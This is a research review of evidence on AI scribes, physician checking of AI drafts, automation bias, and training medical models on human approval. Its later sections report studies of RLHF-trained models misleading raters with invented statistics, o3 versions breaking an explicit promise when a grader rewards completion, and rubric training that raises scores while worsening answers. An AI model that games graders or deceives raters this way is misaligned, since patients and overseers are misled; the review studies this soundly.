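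The measured error rate depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note, as well as on the standard used. In the sentence-by-sentence study, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. If those sentences were scattered at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. They probably cluster, so fewer notes would be affected.

Fox and colleagues found that only 23% of errors were omissions, compared with 54% and 83% for the two products in Biro's simulation. This difference is also due in large part to method. Their models often rejected an omission because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, they found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. The two methods are so different that this agreement may be partly luck.

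NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but that rate means little unless the supplier also discloses how it counted errors. The same caution applies to the error counts from Fox and colleagues, who work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. They have a commercial interest in concluding that scribes need evaluating, although they used none of the company's products to count the errors and have published their prompts and findings.

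### Evidence that review removes errors

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that physicians catch invented content. At a hospital in Seoul, a small language model drafted discharge notes for 50 past emergency patients from their records, not from recorded conversations. Six emergency physicians first wrote all 50 notes by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same patients.

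The researchers checked the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The group did much better than the physicians in the message study, but there was only one error to catch. With six physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 44% to 97%. The physicians had also written their own note on the same patient earlier that day, so they knew the case unusually well.

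The drafts also had six omissions. Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians restored the missing items, but they found that physicians had left out the same item from their handwritten notes in 21 of 36 cases (58%). This suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. It could also mean that people and the model tend to miss the same things, in which case human review would add little protection.

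Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how they had been written. They scored the edited drafts slightly below the untouched ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of five) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45), but higher for conciseness. The differences in completeness and correctness disappeared when the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case. Removing one invented procedure from 50 notes can hardly change an average, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the review was worthwhile. Both sets of drafts scored above the handwritten notes for completeness, correctness and clinical usefulness, but the untouched drafts scored below them for conciseness. Editing a draft took a median of 32 seconds, and writing a note took 69.5 seconds.

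Older evidence comes from notes made with speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, apparently measured as the share of notes containing one. They do not say who reviewed the notes or whether the reviewers could replay the recording, which would make the task much easier. Errors are also easier to catch in dictated notes than in an AI scribe's notes. The physician composes the text when dictating, so a dropped word often leaves a broken sentence, but a scribe can omit a whole symptom and still produce a smooth paragraph.

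### What clinicians change

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI scribes' drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. The notes covered 33 specialties and two AI scribe products. The researchers divided the changes into 713 edits and labeled each by content, using more than one label where necessary.

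Most edits changed medical content. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only about 7% changed tone or the degree of certainty. One clinician corrected a twice-daily dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others narrowed "epilepsy" to a specific type or changed "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians also deleted symptoms that had no basis in the visit.

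Guo and colleagues sorted the edits into five broad types: correcting facts, adding detail that a specialist would want, adjusting how certain a diagnosis sounded, replacing patients' expressions with medical terms, and reorganizing or shortening the text. The researchers described what changed in the text but did not ask clinicians why they changed it. Clinicians filled some omissions from memory, for example that a patient lived with a spouse or had previously seen a kidney specialist.

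These edits are good evidence that many clinicians read their notes properly, since correcting a dose requires reading the line it is on. However, the researchers sampled only edited notes and did not compare the final versions with recordings. A note with three corrections could still lack the patient's allergy.

### Errors left in signed notes

Biro, Taylor and colleagues, and Fox and colleagues all counted errors in drafts. Song and colleagues traced one fabrication into the finished notes, and Guo and colleagues recorded changes but did not look for remaining errors. None measured how many errors a scribe's notes still contain after a clinician has signed them, the figure that matters most to patients. The 7.8% for reviewed dictation is the closest available figure. Independent evidence is limited even for drafts. In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office found few independent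 studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are.

The number of serious errors left in signed notes is very uncertain. At the UC Davis rate, 53 of 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error. If clinicians missed 65% to 75% of these errors, as physicians did with errors planted in messages, 34 to 40 would remain in the signed notes. If they missed one in six, as with the invented splint, about nine would remain.

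Fox and colleagues suggest a study that would narrow this range. Clinicians would review notes with known errors at a realistic speed, and researchers would count the errors the clinicians caught. Ideally, the clinicians would have held the consultations themselves and would review the notes some hours later, so that the study tests their memory. A hospital could also, with patients' consent, keep a sample of recordings and have other clinicians compare them with the signed notes.

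### Language models as a second check

Since clinicians' memories are fallible, some developers and hospitals use an LLM judge, which doesn't get tired, to compare the note with the full transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges catch omissions.

To know exactly which errors each note contained, the researchers first listed the facts established in each transcript and corrected a note until it contained them. From these corrected notes, they made 293 versions with one fact removed and 202 with a statement added or altered. Removing a fact was surprisingly difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note.

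The researchers tried eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs differed in whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The first test measured how often a judge rated the flawed version of a note below the clean one, where guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

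The likely reason is similar to the one Biro gives for people. The model can compare a false statement in the note with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to compare. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and using software to search for a better prompt did not make the judges usable on single notes.

Two remedies worked better because they started with the facts in the transcript and checked whether the note included them. In the first, one model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 38 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another model removes unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second remedy uses a long prompt to have one model do much the same thing in a single pass, and allows it to reason at length.

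The decision rule matters in the first remedy. If the system averages the results instead, a clean note scores 95.3% for coverage and a note with an omission scores 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. The average therefore hides an omission that could hurt the patient, just as a quality rating does.

The researchers also ran the judges on 261 of the real scribe notes from their audit, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the audit had found no error.

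| Judge | Test notes with an omission flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Scribe notes without a known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the test notes, the remedies caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions, with few false alarms. They caught more of the omissions that the researchers had graded critical (39.7% and 58.9%). On real notes, they flagged far more omissions but also raised far more false alarms. Some of those false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict audit had not counted, but clinicians would soon learn to ignore a system that flags 44% of apparently sound notes.

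After the researchers reset the long prompt's threshold for the real notes, it caught 32.2% of omissions and wrongly flagged 5.2% of notes without one. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would catch about 48 of them, miss 102, and wrongly flag about 44 other notes. These rates may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes on which they measured the rates.

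The simple judges did poorly partly because the researchers ran them with little computation. Letting one of them reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A simple judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 20% of omissions with 2% false alarms. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, although in both cases the judges remained much better at spotting false statements than omissions. All of the methods did badly when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The separate check flagged none of 57 such notes and the long prompt flagged four. A clinician who looks only under "allergies" would miss a fact recorded elsewhere, though one who reads the whole note might find it.

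The company designed the separate check itself, so others need to confirm its advantage over simpler judges. The method is also poor at catching inventions, because a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list, so it needs to be used with an ordinary judge. The difference between catching omissions and catching inventions may also explain some of the failures of the Stanford message checker, which used one judge to look for 59 kinds of error.

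The separate check names the missing fact and shows the relevant words in the transcript, so the clinician only has to confirm, for example, that the patient mentioned an allergy to clindamycin, rather than recall it. The long prompt returns only a low score, so the clinician has to reread the note and search their memory again. The separate check flagged 45 of the 87 real notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it appeared to name the same omission that the audit had found. Fox and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who receive such flags correct more of their notes.

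## Reliance: when physicians follow wrong advice from a model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without the checking one would otherwise do. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. It differs from overlooking an error, such as a misspelled drug name in a skimmed draft, because in that case the physician hasn't weighed the model's answer against their own. In a study of reliance, the physician has an independent answer, or the information and time to form one, and the model's answer differs. The physician may read the model's advice carefully and still find it persuasive, so paying more attention would not necessarily help.

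Experience only partly protects physicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The review also cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

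### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means taking a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One number can't capture this, because a physician who always defers takes all the good advice and all the bad. Researchers therefore use two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. It is the share of these in which the physician switched to the model's answer.
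- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. It is the share of these in which the physician kept their own answer.

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. A physician who always defers to the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never defers scores the reverse. A physician who switched at random in 60% of disagreements would score about 60% and 40%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so a total above 100% means that the physician can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

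Both measures require the physician's answer from before they saw the advice. Without that answer, a physician who independently made the same mistake as the model would appear to have followed the model's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. About two thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have occurred without the physician seeing the suggestion, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. One of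 the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### The Pakistan trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether training protects physicians from bad advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of a model's output. The researchers offered half of them ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and both groups could also use conventional resources.

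The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those with unmodified advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points toward this score for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% with flawed advice and 90.5% with unmodified advice.

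The loss in the cases with flawed advice was probably larger than these averages. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the overall gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where the gap would have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

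Because the control group also had AI advice, the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with none. It measured the difference between good and bad advice, which combines the help that physicians lost with the harm the errors did. For example, if a physician would have misdiagnosed a case unaided, good advice might correct the diagnosis while bad advice leaves it wrong. This widens the gap between the groups, even though the bad advice didn't change a correct answer to a wrong one.

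A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. Of the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Scores from the two trials are not comparable, because physicians with a model's genuine advice scored 71.4% in this trial and 84.9% in the other. We therefore can't conclude that flawed advice, which led to a score of 73.3% in the other trial, is better than none.

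*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial also lacked an untrained group. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm but may have reduced it. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than is usual for current models. If the advice were wrong in 5% of cases and physicians responded in the same way, the average loss would be about 1.4 points instead of 14.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. The physicians who saw these scored 7.6 points higher than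 the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, but the physicians may have moved their trust to the traffic light. If all three models had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would have been falsely reassuring.

### How 46 physicians used right and wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each physician's answer before and after they saw the model's advice. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. The study's version used Llama-4 Scout, which clinics can run on their own computers but which is much less capable than the current leading models.

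Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer unaided, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

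| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

When physicians' first answer was wrong and the model's advice was right, they accepted the advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%, the relative AI reliance). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%, the relative self-reliance) and gave it up in the other 17 (35.4%). They were more likely to switch when the advice was right, so they could distinguish good advice from bad, though far from perfectly.

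Wrong advice can explain only 17 of the 23 overturned answers. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had endorsed, perhaps after reconsidering or by mistake.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that a second look at the question could have produced some of the improvement, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The table suggests this effect was small. If thinking again were enough to correct many mistakes, the physicians should have corrected some of the 44 wrong answers where CORA was also wrong, but they corrected none. However, those questions may have been harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought.

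### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one of the cited passages supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer against CORA's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

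Resistance to a wrong answer was 92% (confidence interval 79% to 100%) when no citation seemed to support it and 34.8% (17% to 53%) when one did. The counts are small and the intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The physicians also became worse at telling good advice from bad when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. They adopted 77% of its right answers but kept their own right answer in only 35% of the cases where it was wrong. These two rates add up to 112%, compared with 126% when no citation seemed to support the answer. The physicians often took a passage as proof when it discussed the right disease and drug but lacked the fact that settles the question.

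The citations may not have caused the switches. The physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already leaned towards the answer may have read the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues therefore call their finding observational. They propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

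Trusting a citation was also a reasonable policy. Among disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support it. When no citation seemed to support it, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such disagreements, but the physicians gave up their own answer in only 19. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice partly because they were generally reluctant to switch, which also led them to reject two thirds of the right advice.

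Researchers hope that showing sources will help physicians verify an answer, but the physicians in this study could not look beyond the passages they were shown. Chanda and colleagues hid the titles of the sources, highlighted the relevant sentences and asked participants not to look anything up. In a clinic, physicians could open the full guideline, but they might not, because a passage that appears to settle the matter removes the reason to look.

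### Weighing the corrections against the new errors

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected about 4.8 wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. If the answers had concerned real patients, the new errors would have had to be about 4.8 times as harmful on average as the corrected ones to cancel the benefit. Nothing in the study suggests that they were, though exam questions provide little evidence about harm.

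The physicians could have done better by trusting CORA more. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), and the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6%, so they would have scored higher by copying every answer. Of their 128 wrong final answers, 61 were their own mistakes, which they kept despite right advice from CORA. That is more than three times the 17 cases in which they abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one.

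An earlier trial is a clearer case of underuse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 American physicians access to GPT-4 in late 2023 and limited another 25 to conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The result does not suggest that the physicians copied whatever GPT-4 wrote, but it also does not prove that they rejected good advice, because many had little experience with chatbots and may have asked it poor questions.

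Even so, there are reasons to worry about the new errors beyond how many there are. A patient whose physician abandons a right answer would have received better care without the model. The model also supplies a citation for the mistake, which may discourage a colleague from questioning it. And if a whole department uses the same model, several physicians may make the same mistake, so a colleague's second opinion offers less protection than it used to. These are good reasons to count new errors separately, as Chanda and colleagues recommend, but not to withhold advice that corrects many more errors than it causes, because a patient with an uncorrected misdiagnosis is harmed too.

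Following AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment with an image-analysis system, not a language model, in which medical experts judged whether tumor cells exceeded 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved from their own side of the threshold to the AI's in only 67. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38.

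For language models, the overall results are more favorable. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that clinicians with a model's help did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The studies it pooled had a substantial risk of bias, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

### Whether the physician or the model answers first

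An obvious way to protect physicians' independence is to have them commit to an answer before they see the model's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations of skin diagnoses on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, where the lead author works, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when a language model gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. But they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

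In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found some advantage in showing physicians the model's answer first. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Those who saw its answer first averaged 85%. Those who worked alone first averaged 75% before seeing its answer and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

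The two results are compatible. Seeing the model's answer first probably makes physicians follow it more often, which helps when the model is usually right and hurts when it is wrong. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% on Everett and colleagues' cases, so following it mostly helped. When physicians answered first and then saw the model's advice, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

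Having the physician answer first creates another problem if the model sees that answer, because the model may repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Good reasoning from a clinician raised the share of cases in which a model listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and deliberately misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4. A physician who asks a model to check a diagnosis may therefore get their own mistake back as an apparently independent opinion. It is safer for the physician and the model to answer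 separately before the answers are compared.

### When a second reader adds safety

A clinician and a model can catch each other's errors only when they don't both make them. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore argue that hospitals should measure how often a model and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases unaided, the model would diagnose the same cases, and reviewers would sort the results into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. Two models may each be 90% accurate, but one may be wrong on the same cases as the clinicians while the other is right on the cases they get wrong.

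Physicians and models can be expected to make some of the same errors, because some cases are hard for both and a model that has learned from doctors' writing may have learned their habits of thought. The overlap can be large. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with and without an image-analysis model. Without the model, they were wrong in at most 18% of cases overall. The model was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologists had already been wrong without it in at least 81 of those, or about two thirds.

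Amoei and colleagues illustrate their audit with 1,000 invented cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15, so the clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.7%, of cases. The actual rate is 1.5%, about 2.1 times the expected rate. The researchers suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio exceeds 1.2.

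That rule seems too strict. Although the errors in this example overlap more than chance predicts, the model is right in 80 of the clinician's 95 wrong cases. Whether consulting it reduces errors depends on what clinicians do with the advice. Let C be the number of cases that only the clinician gets wrong and M the number that only the model gets wrong. Let a be relative AI reliance and s relative self-reliance. Consulting the model corrects a × C errors and creates (1 − s) × M new ones, so it reduces errors when

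a × C > (1 − s) × M.

At the reliance rates Chanda and colleagues measured, the clinicians in the example would correct about 51 errors (0.643 × 80) and make about 21 new ones (0.354 × 60), so their total would fall from 95 to 65. If they relied on the model as heavily as those physicians did when a citation seemed to support its answer, they would correct about 62 errors and make about 39 new ones, so their total would fall only to about 73.

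Chanda and colleagues' data would also fail the proposed test. The physicians and CORA were both wrong in 6.0% of decisions, 1.6 times the 3.7% expected if their errors had been independent. Accuracy nevertheless rose by almost 12 points. The overlap still mattered because the physicians corrected none of those 44 errors, which made up about a third of all the errors that remained. The two reliance measures exclude such cases, so a tool can score well on both and still offer no protection when the physician and the model are both wrong.

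The test is also hard to pass, even for a model that deserves to. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases. The researchers recommend repeating the audit while clinicians use the model and counting corrected and new errors, which would show more directly whether the model helps. They also propose a tighter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm. This makes sense because average results can improve while results in emergencies get worse.

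A human reader may still be a better check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 cases in which models' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled physicians' errors. But this advantage lasts only while the physician forms an independent judgment. They recommend that clinicians record their own view before seeing the model's, and that hospitals send disagreements to another clinician who has seen neither answer. An inbox that displays a finished draft beneath the patient's message undermines independent judgment unless the physician decides how urgent the message is before reading the draft.

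## The argument from missed errors to training on human approval

Physicians who overlook an error when they check a draft may also overlook it when they rate answers for a developer. This possibility leads to an argument against relying on human approval to train medical language models:

1. Physicians score models' answers highly.
2. They miss a substantial share of the errors in such text.
3. Training on approval rewards what raters notice.
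4. So this training can leave, or even favor, errors that raters miss.

Premises 1 and 2 rest on medical evidence. Premise 3 follows partly from how the training works, but the experiments that test it either come from outside medicine or use software as the rater. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by training a medical model on physicians' approval and comparing how many errors physicians miss in its answers before and after the training.

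### What the medical premises contribute

Premise 1 is fairly well supported, since physicians often rate current models' answers above those of other physicians. But the argument barely depends on it, because raters who disliked most answers could still miss the same errors. High scores matter mainly because the developer then has few complaints to learn from.

Premise 2 has less support. At least 65% of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed each planted error, but the simulation included only 20 physicians and four errors. For training, it also matters whether raters miss some kinds of error more than others, because if they missed every kind equally often, approval would still tend to favor the model with fewer errors. The evidence on this is mixed. Clinicians find omissions in notes and summaries hard to spot, but Biro's physicians caught omissions in messages about as often as other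 errors.

### How training can favor an error

Training on human approval penalizes an error more the more often raters notice it, so even an error they miss 70% of the time is still penalized. If 1,000 rated answers lack an urgent warning and raters mark down 300 of them, the reward model can learn from those 300 examples that the warning matters. Training on imperfect approval can thus remove errors that any single rater would probably miss.

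Training on human approval can't do much about errors that almost no rater notices. It can even increase errors that raters sometimes notice, if the change that causes them also adds enough of what raters like. Suppose raters catch 80% of wrong drug names but only 30% of missing warnings. A change to the model removes a wrong drug name from five answers in every 100 but drops a needed warning from ten others. Raters now notice four fewer wrong names and three more missing warnings. Complaints fall by one while errors rise by five, so training on approval would tend to keep the change.

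### Time-limited raters and a disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human raters. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five online freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

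RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. Wrong answers also became more convincing. In one version of the reading task, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterward. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

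Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model could rarely learn to answer correctly. The reward model was given no passage, so it could only favor arguments that sounded right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design because human evaluators often work under the same constraint.

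Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they retrained a model for only one version of the reading task. For the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training. The programming result is therefore still some evidence, but the raters were ten students judging code from a small, outdated model, so we can learn little from it about physicians and current models.

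Most medical rating studies have a flaw similar to the one in the reading task, because physicians judged replies to patients without seeing the chart, and some of the models had not seen it either. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, neither the model nor the raters would have the facts needed to tell a right answer from a plausible one. The disputed experiment is arguably better evidence about that situation than about RLHF in general.

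### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behavior follows its developers' wishes or whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In some documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and in others the two preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

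The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its invented documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what the grader rewarded, and more so than the early version's. The documents did not create the late version's dishonesty, because it had broken the promise about as often before it was trained on them.

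This supports premise 3 only indirectly, because the tasks were in coding and none involved a human rater missing an error. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If medical models behaved the same way, a good test score would be weaker evidence of how they perform in conversations that nobody grades.

### How physicians' judgments reach current models

Developers can have physicians choose between answers (as in RLHF), write good answers for a model to imitate, or write rubrics in advance for software to apply.

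More than 260 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries review sample answers for OpenAI, checking their accuracy, clarity, completeness, caution and usefulness. OpenAI also asks them to identify where an answer lacks important context, sounds too confident or should do more to encourage someone to seek care. These instructions direct physicians' attention to omissions, unlike a request that only asks which answer they prefer. OpenAI turns the feedback into rubrics but has not said how much of it is also used directly as a reward in training.

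Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped write the HealthBench criteria. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, which may name facts to include or jargon to avoid. The health technology outlet HTN (2025) explains that the software adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides the total by the maximum possible score.

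Premise 3 is probably most worrying where developers train on ordinary users' reactions. Chandna and colleagues doubt the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but they accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. A patient who gives a health answer a thumbs-up usually knows much less than a physician about what the answer left out.

### How a rubric catches a missed emergency

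*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training with rubrics, includes a question from someone who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and wants to know the cause. An answer could explain whiplash and seat belt bruises, recommend rest and wish the person a quick recovery, but fail to tell them to get examined urgently. Abdominal pain after a crash can mean internal bleeding. Yet everything the answer does say may be true, and a rater who reads it for an overall impression may find nothing to object to.

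A rubric can help a grader catch a missing instruction to seek urgent care. Its author lists, from the question alone, what any good answer needs before seeing a fluent one, so the grader only has to check whether the answer includes that instruction.

The rubric for this question has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8. The criteria about recognizing the emergency total 59 points, so an answer could fail all of them and still score 174 out of 233, or 75%. Someone reading the results for each criterion would see the missed emergency, but training on the total score alone would treat the answer as fairly good.

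### Training on medical rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such totals, with a language model grading its answers. After training, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored answers against HealthBench's usual criteria and against separate physician-written criteria about whether an answer got the main decision right. The researchers kept these separate criteria out of training. They also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

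| Model | Usual HealthBench criteria | Physicians' criteria on the main decision | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| Trained on rubric totals | 31.9 | 26.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 34.7 | 36.8 | 65.1 |
| Trained to imitate example answers | 35.1 | 66.3 | 59.5 |

Training on rubric totals improved the usual score but halved the score on the main decision. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was to avoid wordy text that could distract the user from seeking care.

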